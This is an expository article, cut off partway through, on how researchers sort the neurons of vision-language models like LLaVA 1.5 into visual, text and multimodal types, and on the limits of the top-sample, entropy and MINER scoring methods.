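# Sorting the neurons of vision-language models into visual, text and multimodal types

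## Neurons, image tokens and text tokens in a vision-language assistant

A vision-language assistant is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. The language model contains several hundred thousand small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for every piece of the input. Researchers have tried to sort these neurons into visual neurons for pictures, text neurons for words, and multimodal neurons for both. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this for LLaVA 1.5, an openly released assistant from 2023 that is still a common test subject. They added an "unknown" type for neurons that respond strongly to neither pictures nor words. Other groups have used different tests and got different results.

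People want the labels for several reasons. Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in their survey, *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, that users need to understand how a model combines pictures and words before they can trust it in high-stakes work. *NeuPAT* (2026) estimates which neurons matter for language and which for vision, then limits how far training on pictures may change each neuron, so that the model keeps its skill with text. The labels can also guide steering, which means altering the output of chosen neurons to change an answer. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) tries this on four vision-language tasks. The effects of steering can be strong but crude. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take sound instead of images. By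 shifting neurons tied to both audio and text, they made one model report a "happy" speaker for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them without steering.

### The 2021 finding in CLIP

The idea of a multimodal neuron in an artificial network comes from work on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. OpenAI trained CLIP's image half and text half together on pairs of images and text from the internet. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the image half that respond to one subject in many forms. Their best-known example fires for a photograph of a spider, for Spider-Man and for a picture of the word "spider". They took the name from neuroscience, where a 2005 study had described a human neuron that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. They judged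 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several different things, and they could not yet interpret the other 6%.

OpenAI's own account, *Multimodal neurons*, also described a weakness that follows from this. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing that neuron to fire. In Feucht and Bau's course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), Feucht expresses reservations about the comparison with the brain, pointing out that CLIP has to map images to high-level meanings to succeed at its training task, and that the Halle Berry result is contentious among neuroscientists.

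*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* covers only CLIP's image half, so "text" there means words that appear inside a picture. A vision-language assistant processes both pictures and written text in the same network, so we also have to ask which kind of input a given neuron is working on, a question that did not arise for CLIP's image half.

### From a picture to 576 image tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA 1.5, which consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The image encoder is a CLIP model, though of a different design from the one Goh and colleagues mainly studied. It cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square, and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. The projector, a small two-layer network, converts each vector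 to the length the language model uses for words, which is 4,096 numbers in the smaller version. The converted vectors are the image tokens. The language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion weights depending on the version.

The words of the prompt become vectors too, through a lookup table, and the model joins the two sets into one sequence:

$$I = [v_1, \dots, v_{576},\; t_1, \dots, t_{N_T}]$$

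where each $v$ is an image token and each $t$ a text token. From here on the same layers, with the same weights, process both. A question of twenty tokens sits next to 576 image tokens, so most of the input is picture.

Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA 1.5, had learned from text before it received any image tokens, so every neuron labeled "visual" in it began as a neuron in a text model. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 in two stages. The first used 558,000 image-text pairs to align the visual vectors with the word vectors, and the second used 665,000 examples of instructions and answers to adjust the whole language model. The image encoder, CLIP, had already learned from captioned images, so some of the matching between pictures and words has probably happened before a picture reaches the language model. A neuron that responds to both pictures of doughnuts and the word "doughnut"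 may do so partly because of CLIP.

### One neuron and its activation

The language model of the 7-billion-weight version is a stack of 32 layers. Each layer first runs attention, which adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, and then a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the feed-forward layer in a simplified form, with $x$ for the token's vector after attention:

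$$f = W_U\,\sigma(W_B\,x)$$

The matrix $W_B$ has 11,008 rows. The layer takes the dot product of each row with $x$, which is large when $x$ resembles the row. The function $\sigma$ then suppresses low values. Each of the 11,008 resulting numbers scales one column of $W_U$, and the layer adds the scaled columns to the token's vector. A neuron is one row of $W_B$, which detects a pattern in $x$, together with the corresponding column of $W_U$. Its activation is the number that scales the column.

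In a toy example from Feucht and Bau, a neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and its input is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, and since their $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the activation is also 0.666. A neuron in LLaVA 1.5 7B computes its activation the same way, but with 4,096 weights.

The model has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total. Each neuron outputs one activation per token, so a single picture produces about 203 million activations on its image tokens alone. A neuron's label summarizes its activations over thousands of pictures in one word.

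The formula above leaves out a detail that affects what researchers measure. Vicuna's feed-forward layer, like those of many current models, multiplies two quantities together:

$$f = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Xu and colleagues define the activation as the output of the activation function, which taken literally is the gate, $\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)$. Lin and colleagues use the product that enters $W_{\text{down}}$. The gate never falls below about −0.28, while the product can be a large negative number. A neuron with a high gate value also writes almost nothing if the other factor in the product is near zero. Whether a neuron counts as active therefore depends on which number the researchers recorded. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) uses a broader definition of a neuron, counting any row or column of the model's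 weight matrices, including the attention weights.

### How attention carries the picture into the words

Without attention, a neuron could receive information from the picture only on image tokens. Attention compares each token's vector with those of the tokens before it and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. Zhang and colleagues stress that no other part of the model passes information between positions. A mask stops any token from drawing on later ones. In their set-up the picture comes before the question, so information flows from image tokens to question tokens but not back. For a given picture and the same text before it, a neuron's activations on the image tokens are therefore identical whatever the user goes on to ask.

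Zhang and colleagues measured how much this flow matters in the 40-layer version of LLaVA 1.5, which has 13 billion weights. They used six kinds of question about photographs, all of which the model could already answer. They blocked the question tokens from attending to the image tokens, nine layers at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking in the lowest layers cut it by about 60% on average. Blocking around the tenth layer cut it by about 21% for four of the six kinds of question, and by less for the other two. In the lowest layers, the loss came mainly from blocking patches outside the objects mentioned in the question. Near layer ten, it came mainly from blocking the patches that showed those objects. Blocking the last token, where the answer appears, from attending directly to the image made little difference in most tasks, but blocking it from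 attending to the question cut the probability by up to about 30%. *What's in the Image?* (2024) finds the same one-way flow but places most of it in the middle layers, so the exact depth is less certain than the direction.

However, the model also uses the direct route from picture to answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that blocking a route only tests whether the model can manage without it. They ran the assistant Qwen3-VL-4B on two pictures with the same question and moved the text tokens' vectors from one run into the other, so that the text tokens carried information about one picture and the image tokens about the other. When the question was where one object stood relative to another, the answer matched the text tokens' picture in 98% of cases with simple drawn shapes and 91% with natural images. When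 the question was what an object is, the answer matched the image tokens' picture in 100% and 97% of cases. Even for these questions, the text tokens usually carried enough information for a correct answer. When the researchers replaced the picture with random noise and kept the text vectors from a run with the real picture, the model still answered correctly at least 81.9% of the time on every task. They report that the key findings also hold in LLaVA 1.5.

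A neuron that fires on a text token can be hard to label. If it fires on the word "dog" in a question about a photograph, it may be responding to the word, or to information that attention has copied into the word's vector from the patches that show the dog. The activation is a single number and does not separate the two. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to keep the words fixed and change the picture.

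### Three meanings of "visual neuron"

In a hypothetical example, a user shows the assistant a photograph of a yellow bus and asks what colour the bus is. Neuron A fires on the image patches that contain yellow paint. Neuron B doesn't fire on any patch but fires on the word "colour" in the question, and only when the question comes with a picture. Neuron C fires on the last token before the answer and raises the score of the word "yellow". All three could reasonably be called visual neurons.

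Most literally, a visual neuron is one that fires on image tokens. Xu and colleagues use this meaning and classify neurons by counting the strongly activated tokens of each kind. By this standard Neuron A is visual and the other two are text neurons, even though B depends entirely on the picture. Neuron A would also count as visual if it fired on yellow paint in every photograph but never changed an answer, because the standard doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output.

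A visual neuron can also be defined as one that matters to the model when an image is given, whichever tokens it fires on. *NeuPAT* uses this definition. It runs one set of inputs with text only and another with pictures, and scores each neuron on both by combining its activation strength with the weights through which it writes its output. The difference between the two scores gives the neuron's preference, and a separate number gives its overall importance. Under this definition, neuron B counts as visual. The comparison is essential because a prompt with a picture also contains words, so a neuron that handles grammar will look important on both sets. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* switches off a neuron and counts it as important if the model's output changes by more than a set amount. It then looks for neurons that pass this test in both a text-only model and a vision-language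 model.

In the remaining meaning, a visual neuron is one that helps to write an answer that depends on the image, as neuron C does. *From Heads to Neurons* comes close to this meaning. It ranks neurons by their causal effect on question answering, reading text in images, captioning and retrieval, and keeps the top 1% for each task. Many of these neurons serve more than one task, and the shared neurons, especially those that also serve question answering, score higher than the specialised ones. A problem with this meaning is that neuron C contributes by helping to produce a word, so it may be just as useful when someone asks what colour a banana is without showing a picture. This may partly explain why researchers who score neurons by their contribution have reported multimodal neurons even in transformers trained only on text.

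## Typing a neuron by the inputs that excite it most

One way to find out what a neuron does is to run the model on many inputs, keep the few that excite the neuron most, and look at what they have in common. Bills and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to explain neurons in a text-only model. Xu and colleagues extended it to assistants that also take pictures. They hold that some neurons respond only to pictures, some only to words and some to both, and that a neuron's strongest responses are enough to tell which kind it is.

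Xu and colleagues first looked at the responses of many neurons by eye, then wrote a rule to find the patterns they had seen automatically among all 352,256 neurons of LLaVA 1.5 7B. The types therefore came before the rule, and the researchers chose the rule's cut-offs. They first posted the work in February 2025, and ACM Multimedia 2025 accepted it.

### The 50 strongest samples

Xu and colleagues ran 23,000 image-text pairs from LLaVA 1.5's training data through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on every image and text token. Each pair consists of a photograph from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, and a detailed description. One of their illustrations shows a photograph of a stack of pink frosted doughnuts, a prompt to describe the image, and a description of the doughnuts.

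For each neuron, they then kept the 50 samples that contained its highest activations, about one sample in 460. This makes the analysis manageable, since the full set of pictures produces about 4.7 trillion activations on image tokens alone. These samples are also the clearest examples of what the neuron responds to.

The drawback is that inputs outside the top 50 have no effect on the label. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on the word "umbrella" and consistently reaches 6 on striped fabric. If its top 50 inputs all have descriptions that mention umbrellas, its response to stripes shows up only where an umbrella happens to be striped. The neuron could respond to stripes in thousands of other photographs and still get the same label.

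The choice of data matters for a similar reason. Because the language model was earlier trained on text, some of its neurons may respond best to program code or to languages other than English. For such a neuron, the 50 strongest samples among descriptions of everyday photographs would give little evidence of its main function.

### Testing one sample

For each of the 50 samples, Xu and colleagues ask whether the neuron responded to the picture and whether it responded to the words. A sample is visual-activated if more than 4 image tokens have an activation above 2. It is text-activated if more than 2 text tokens have an activation above 3. Writing $a(\cdot)$ for the neuron's activation on a token, the tests are:

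$$\text{visual-activated:}\quad \#\{i : a(v_i) > 2\} > 4$$

$$\text{text-activated:}\quad \#\{j : a(t_j) > 3\} > 2$$

The two answers together give the sample one of four types:

| | Text-activated | Not text-activated |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual-activated** | multimodal sample | visual sample |
| **Not visual-activated** | text sample | unknown sample |

Xu and colleagues show their example activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and the cut-offs presumably refer to the same scale. Bills and colleagues set 10 to each neuron's highest activation. If Xu and colleagues did the same, an activation of 2 is a fifth of the neuron's peak, and a neuron that always fires weakly gets its label in the same way as one that fires strongly.

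In their examples, a neuron in layer 27 reached 8 on a sample's image tokens and 0 on its text tokens, and they present it as a visual neuron. A neuron in layer 8 reached 7 on the words but only 1 on the picture, below the cut-off of 2, so it is a text neuron. Among the multimodal neurons, one in layer 29 reached 10 on the picture and 4 on the words, and one in layer 31 reached 5 on the picture and 9 on the words. A multimodal neuron can respond more than twice as strongly to one kind of input as to the other. The neuron in layer 29 only narrowly clears the text cut-off, and with a cut-off of 4 the same sample would have counted as visual.

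A neuron that responds to something large passes the tests easily. Five image tokens are less than 1% of the 576 in a picture, so a neuron that fires on sky or grass passes whenever a strip of it is visible. Three text tokens would be 3% of a 100-token description.

These tests are hard to pass for a neuron with a narrow response, because they count tokens and ignore how far each response exceeds the cut-off. For example, a neuron might fire at 10 on the word "umbrella" and on nothing else. If a description mentions the umbrella once or twice, and each mention is a single token, the sample isn't text-activated. A neuron that fires only on objects covering four patches or fewer fails the visual test in the same way. The samples for both neurons would be labelled unknown, even though each neuron has a clear preference. The unknown type therefore mixes neurons that respond to nothing in particular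 with neurons that respond strongly to something small or rare.

### From 50 samples to a label

A neuron's 50 sample types give it four numbers, $p_v$, $p_t$, $p_m$ and $p_u$, for visual, text, multimodal and unknown:

$$p_v = \frac{\text{number of visual samples}}{50}, \qquad p_v + p_t + p_m + p_u = 1$$

and likewise for the other three. Xu and colleagues call these numbers the probabilities that the neuron belongs to each type. Each one is simply a share of the 50 samples, so it moves in steps of 0.02. It describes how consistently the neuron's best inputs fall into one type, and it isn't an estimate of how likely the label is to be correct.

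One way to label a neuron is to pick the type with the largest of the four shares. Xu and colleagues mark such labels with the ending "-prone", as in "visual-prone". Their example is a neuron with shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which in the order given above means 20 visual, 5 text, 15 multimodal and 10 unknown samples. They call this neuron text-prone. This looks like a slip, since the text share is the smallest of the four and the largest share makes the neuron visual-prone.

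Even the corrected label, visual-prone, leaves out a good deal. The multimodal samples are also text-activated, so the neuron responded to words in 20 of its 50 best samples (40%) and to the picture in 35 (70%). A reader who knew only the label would probably not guess that the neuron reacts to words so often. If the four categories had 14, 12, 12 and 12 samples, the largest share would be only 28%.

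### How many neurons have a clear type

Xu and colleagues also apply a stricter standard, counting only neurons for which one of the four probabilities is above 80%, which takes at least 41 of the 50 samples. They do this for LLaVA 1.5 and the 8-billion-weight version of InternVL 2.5, another openly released assistant. The last row of the table is 100% minus the shares of the four types.

| Type with a probability above 80% | LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | InternVL 2.5 (8B) |
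|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| None of these | 69.2% | 69.5% |

In LLaVA 1.5 this comes to roughly 19,000 visual neurons, 50,000 text neurons, 19,000 multimodal neurons and 20,000 unknown neurons. About 244,000 neurons, more than two thirds of the total, don't reach 80% for any type, and the proportion that fall short in InternVL 2.5 is almost the same.

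The neurons that do pass are good evidence that the types exist. If each of a neuron's 50 samples were equally likely to be any of the four types, the chance of 41 or more landing on one type would be less than one in a thousand trillion. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence, because a neuron's strongest samples tend to resemble one another. If all 50 are photographs of doughnuts with similar descriptions, they will probably all get the same type. Still, thousands of neurons respond to pictures and hardly at all to words in almost all of their strongest samples, and thousands of others do the reverse.

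The other 69% are harder to describe. Some may be close to having a type. A neuron with 25 visual and 25 multimodal samples responded to the picture every time and to the words half the time, but it reaches 80% on neither type. The neuron in the worked example also has no type. Others may respond to different things in different samples, or sit near the cut-offs, so that small changes in activation move their samples from one type to another. For most neurons, then, the rule gives only a tendency. The claim that a neuron is responsible "only" for pictures or only for words applies at most to the minority that passes, and even there it is a little too strong, because a neuron with 41 visual samples counts as visual even if the other nine are all text samples.

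Nearly the same share of neurons passes in both models (30.8% and 30.5%), and Xu and colleagues describe the results as similar, but the balance between types differs. By this standard, LLaVA 1.5 has more than twice as many text neurons as visual neurons, while InternVL 2.5 has about one and a half times as many visual neurons as text neurons and more than twice LLaVA 1.5's share of unknown neurons. The difference may be real, because the models have different language models and image encoders. But the shares also depend on the cut-offs, and a cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. The figures are much better evidence that both models contain neurons of each type than they are for any general claim about how many there are.

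### One concept in pictures and words

Xu and colleagues counted the neurons of each type in every layer and tested what the model loses when they switch neurons off. They also looked at what individual neurons respond to, and their most striking examples are multimodal. One neuron activates strongly on both image patches that show doughnuts and text about doughnuts. They found that in most cases a multimodal neuron responds to the same concept in images and text. This resembles the spider neuron in CLIP, except that here the words are text tokens rather than pictures of words.

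The example neurons are numbered 600, 800, 1800, 3900 and 6100 within their layers, all multiples of 100, so they were probably not hand-picked from the whole model. The pattern suggests that the researchers inspected every hundredth neuron, or some of those, which would have given them far fewer neurons to search for striking examples.

However, the agreement between picture and words comes from looking at examples, and the rule doesn't check for it. The two tests count strongly activated tokens on each side without comparing their content. A neuron that fires on patches of grass and on the word "with" would pass both tests in any long description of a lawn and count as multimodal, just as the doughnut neuron does. The 5.5% of neurons in LLaVA 1.5 classed as clearly multimodal therefore respond to both kinds of token, but it is unknown how many of them respond to the same concept in both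 forms.

The paired data also makes agreement more likely. In these 23,000 samples, each description is about the photograph beside it, so a sample with doughnuts in the picture almost always has doughnuts in the text. The rule therefore can't be used to determine whether a neuron that fires on the word "doughnut" is responding to the word or to picture information that attention has brought there.

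### Explaining neurons automatically

There are hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to describe by hand. For text models, Bills and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to explain a neuron from its activations, then to predict the activations from the explanation alone. If the predictions match the real activations, the explanation is probably good. Xu and colleagues changed both steps to adapt the procedure to pictures.

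In the first step, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both text and images, acts as the explainer and receives several of the neuron's top samples. For the text, it gets a list of tokens with their activations. It can't get the same list for the picture, because it divides pictures into tokens that don't correspond to the patches in LLaVA 1.5. Xu and colleagues first tried to describe the patches with codes from VQ-GAN, a network that translates a picture into a sequence of code numbers. This failed because GPT-4o would have needed more examples to learn the codes than fit in its input. They then adjusted the picture's transparency so that the more a patch activates the neuron, the more clearly it shows. GPT-4o uses this to write an explanation, such as "concept related to lamps" for a neuron that fires on the patches showing a desk lamp.

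In the second step, a simulator predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation. For text, GPT-4o is again the simulator and predicts an activation for each token. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o can't locate objects in pictures precisely enough, so for pictures they used Grounded SAM 2, which outlines the objects that match a given phrase. Every patch inside the outline gets a simulated activation of 1, and the rest get 0. For the lamp neuron, the simulator assigns a 1 to the patches that show the desk lamp.

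The score for an explanation is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$ over the tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The scores were 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal neurons. These are correlations, and their squares show that the simulated activations account for only about 3% to 6% of the variation in the real ones. Xu and colleagues compared the scores with random sampling, which is a modest standard.

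Low scores can mean that the explanations are wrong, but for pictures the method itself also lowers them. Real activations vary from patch to patch, while the simulator outputs only 0 or 1. The outline may also be much larger than the part of the object that excites the neuron. Suppose that a neuron fires equally on 10 patches that show a lamp's bulb, and GPT-4o explains it as a lamp neuron. If the lamp covers 100 of the 576 patches, the simulator marks all 100. The explanation is nearly right, but the correlation is only 0.29.

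Grounded SAM 2 is also limited to finding things that a phrase can name. It should work well for a neuron that responds to lamps or people, and poorly for one that responds to blurred backgrounds or the left edge of the picture. This may partly explain why visual neurons have the lowest score, although another possible reason is that their functions are harder to put into words.

The low scores cast doubt on the explanations more than on the types. A neuron that fires only on image tokens is visual by the rule, even if GPT-4o describes poorly what it detects. The scores do weaken the idea that each neuron stands for a concept that one short phrase can capture. The doughnut and lamp neurons fit that idea well, but with average correlations this low, they can't be typical of the neurons that Xu and colleagues scored.

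### Neurons that mix concepts

Xu and colleagues also found neurons that respond to more than one concept, as Goh and colleagues had in CLIP. These neurons are a problem for an approach that relies on the strongest responses. If a neuron fires most strongly on one concept and somewhat less on another, its top 50 samples may include only the stronger concept, and its explanation and type will then miss the other. If both concepts reach the top 50, GPT-4o has to fit unrelated examples into one explanation. When one concept appears mainly in pictures and the other mainly in words, the samples also divide between visual and text, and the neuron may end up among the 69% without a clear type, even though its response to each concept is clear.

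A common answer is to analyze units other than single neurons. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025) also describes a pipeline that writes explanations automatically, but for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers inserted one into a layer of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA 1.5, and trained it while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

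One of the resulting features is active on pictures of canoes and kayaks on water. When the researchers asked the model for a story about two people based on an image, the story began in a cosy living room. After they fixed the feature at a high value, the story was about paddling on calm water. This kind of change supports an explanation better than a correlation does, because it shows that the feature influences what the model writes. But it is only indirect evidence about neurons, since a feature usually draws on many of them and its label may not fit any single one.

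## Scoring a neuron by how often and how strongly it fires

Xu and colleagues label a neuron by its 50 strongest samples out of 23,000. Other researchers think the label should depend on all of the neuron's activations, including the many tokens on which it fires weakly or not at all. They run the model on a large set of inputs, record the neuron's activation on every token, and summarize the activations in a few numbers. For the umbrella neuron that also responds to stripes, these numbers would reflect its response to every striped shirt in the data.

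Researchers first used this method to test whether a text model has neurons for particular languages, such as French or Chinese. They later applied the same calculation to different kinds of image and to the distinction between images and text.

### Activation frequency

The simplest summary is how often a neuron fires. Its activation frequency for one kind of input is the share of that input's tokens on which its activation $a$ is above zero:

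$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i > 0]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a neuron in LLaVA 1.5 fires on 230 of a picture's 576 image tokens, its frequency on that picture is 0.40.

Most of these researchers record a neuron's gate value, for which zero is a natural cut-off. In models such as Vicuna, the gate is positive exactly when the weighted sum going into it is positive, so a neuron "fires" whenever the token's vector points even slightly in the direction of the neuron's input weights. Using zero avoids choosing a threshold by hand, whereas Xu and colleagues had to choose four to classify a sample. However, an activation of 0.01 then counts as much as one of 10.

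### The entropy rule for languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, built a selection criterion on this frequency. They worked with text-only models, mainly Meta's LLaMA-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, and collected 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. For each neuron they computed one frequency per language, $f_1, \dots, f_l$, and scaled the frequencies to sum to one:

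$$q_k = \frac{f_k}{\sum_{j} f_j}$$

They then took the entropy of the scaled values, which they call language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} q_k \log q_k$$

Entropy is high when the values are spread evenly and low when one or two of them make up most of the total. With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally often in all of them has an entropy of about 1.95 nats (using natural logarithms), while one that fires only on French has an entropy of 0.

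Tang and colleagues count a neuron as specific to a language if its entropy is among the lowest 1% in the model and its firing frequency in that language exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all the frequencies they measured. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 it was 0.515, so a French neuron there has to fire on more than half of French tokens. The threshold removes neurons that hardly fire in any language.

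In that model the rule picked out about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Each language other than English had roughly 5,000 to 6,200 of them, while English had only 836. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer specialised neurons because it dominates the model.

The researchers checked the labels by switching the neurons off and having GPT-4 grade the model's answers out of 10. Switching off the French neurons lowered the average score for French from 4.19 to 2.50. The score for Spanish, which is closely related to French, fell from 3.51 to 2.29, and the score for Chinese only from 4.30 to 3.69. When the researchers selected neurons by mean activation instead of frequency, switching them off interfered more with other languages, so for languages, how often a neuron fired was a better guide than how strongly it fired.

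### From languages to kinds of image

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, applied the rule to two vision-language assistants, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. In place of languages they used five domains of image, each with its own set of questions: everyday scenes, medicine, driving, documents and remote sensing, which means pictures taken from the air or from space. They kept the formula and the 1% cut-off, again with a frequency threshold to decide which domains a neuron belonged to. The counts for the two language models were:

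| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 683 | 410 |
| Medicine | 915 | 774 |
| Driving | 1,536 | 1,567 |
| Documents | 423 | 556 |
| Remote sensing | 2,120 | 1,419 |

Huo and colleagues take a larger count to mean that a domain is more demanding for the model. However, "domain-specific" is a loose description, because some of these neurons must belong to two or more domains. Both assistants use a Vicuna with 352,256 neurons, 1% of which is about 3,500, but the counts add up to 5,677 for LLaVA-NeXT and 4,726 for InstructBLIP.

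*MMNeuron* found neurons that prefer certain subjects inside a vision-language assistant, but its rule pools the image and text tokens of each domain. A medical neuron in this table might therefore fire on the patches of an X-ray, on the word "tumour" in a question, or on both.

### The same rule for pictures and words

Separating them takes only a small change. Let $f_v$ be a neuron's frequency on image tokens and $f_t$ its frequency on text tokens. The modality entropy is:

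$$H = -q_v \ln q_v - q_t \ln q_t, \qquad q_v = \frac{f_v}{f_v+f_t}, \quad q_t = \frac{f_t}{f_v+f_t}$$

The entropy is 0 when the neuron fires on only one kind of token and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when the neuron fires equally often on both.

Suppose a neuron fires on 40% of image tokens and 10% of text tokens. The scaled values are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.179 + 0.322, or about 0.50 nats. A second neuron that fires on 4% of image tokens and 1% of text tokens has the same scaled values and entropy, even though it fires on about 23 patches of an average picture and the first fires on about 230. The scaling step removes all information about how active a neuron is. With only two modalities, the entropy depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies. A neuron that fires four times as often on text tokens as on image tokens also scores 0.50, so a further step has to determine which modality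 the neuron fires on more often.

The same problem affects neurons that fire equally often for both kinds of input. Frequencies of 0.60 and 0.60 give the maximum entropy, and so do 0.01 and 0.01, but most people would call the first neuron multimodal and the second unknown. *NeuPAT* separates such cases by response strength. Its "shared" and "reserve" neurons both respond about equally to the two kinds of input, but the shared ones respond strongly and the reserve ones weakly.

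The frequency threshold in Tang and colleagues' rule is meant to exclude inactive neurons, but it would also remove many interesting ones. At 0.515, a visual neuron would have to fire on an average of at least 297 of the 576 patches in a picture. The neuron in the first example, with a frequency of 0.40, would fail. So would nearly any neuron that responds to one kind of object, such as a doughnut or a lamp, because most pictures don't contain the object and it rarely fills half the frame in those that do. A much lower threshold would keep these neurons, but also many that fire on scattered patches for no clear reason. The threshold matters in text models too. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the rule to programming languages, describes LAPE as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds".

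The 1% cut-off also can't be used to estimate how many visual neurons a model has. In a model the size of LLaVA 1.5 7B, it selects about 3,500 candidates whether the model has a hundred strongly selective neurons or a hundred thousand. To estimate the proportion, a researcher would need a fixed limit on the entropy, such as 0.50, which means a neuron must fire at least four times as often on one modality as on the other.

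As of October 2026, no published paper appears to have applied the entropy rule to image tokens versus text tokens, so there are no measured proportions to compare with those of Xu and colleagues. Recent work on modality uses other scores. For example, *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) selects text, visual and multimodal neurons by how much they contribute to the answer.

### What followed the 2024 papers

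Several papers use the entropy rule to find other kinds of neurons. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to separate neurons for a culture from neurons for its language. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) uses it to find neurons for classes of sound in an audio model, but measures frequency as a share of samples rather than tokens. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) includes it among four methods for finding neurons for emotions in speech.

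The most relevant test for vision-language assistants comes from Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They compared several frequency-based rules on three assistants, using multiple-choice questions about photographs from 25 cultural groups. They recorded activations only on questions that the model answered correctly, and they put image and text tokens together. Every rule selected 1% of the neurons for each culture. Two of the alternatives to entropy were:

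- **Mean difference:** how far the neuron's frequency for one culture lies from its average frequency over all cultures, in either direction.
- **Margin:** the gap between the neuron's highest frequency and its second highest. The neuron counts only for the culture where it fires most often.

If the neurons are specific to a culture, switching them off should reduce accuracy more on questions about that culture than on questions about others. The entropy rule produced almost no such gap. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy fell by 4.43 points on the neurons' own culture and 4.44 points on the rest, so the neurons affected accuracy but were not specific to one culture. The margin rule worked much better in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where accuracy fell by 5.52 points on the neurons' own culture and 0.64 on the others. It also gave the largest gap in Pangea-7B. In the LLaVA model,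 the mean difference did slightly better than the margin rule, but both gaps were under one point.

This result is a reason to check the entropy rule before using it, but it may have little bearing on separating visual neurons from text neurons. All of the questions were in English and came with photographs, so how often a neuron fires probably varies much less between cultures than between image tokens and text tokens.

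For two modalities the margin is simply $|f_v - f_t|$, and it brings back the information that entropy discards:

| Frequency on image tokens | Frequency on text tokens | Entropy (nats) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The margin separates the first two neurons, which have the same entropy. But it gives the first and third neurons the same score, although the third fires on most words and only somewhat more often on pictures. The mean difference would not work with two modalities, because both frequencies are equally far from their average. Each neuron would get the same score for images as for text, so the lists of visual and text neurons would be identical.

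### MINER's five scores

Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply this kind of scoring to modalities, in *MINER*. They objected that the rules for languages and domains assign each sample to a single category, which doesn't suit a sample made of a picture and a question. They also objected that those rules rely on frequency alone, although a neuron that fires weakly all the time may matter less than one that fires strongly on a few tokens. Their method has four stages, and they used it on two assistants, Qwen2-VL for images and video and Qwen2-Audio for sound.

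The first stage sorts the input tokens by modality. Text, image, video and audio tokens each form a set, as do "special" tokens, the separators and placeholders that a model adds to its input. The method then treats each set as if it were an input of only one kind.

The second stage gives the neuron a score for each set. For a set $m$ of $I_m$ tokens with activations $a_1, \dots, a_{I_m}$, there are five scores. The first three are the frequency, the mean and the maximum:

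$$\frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[a_j > 0], \qquad \frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{j} a_j, \qquad \max_j a_j$$

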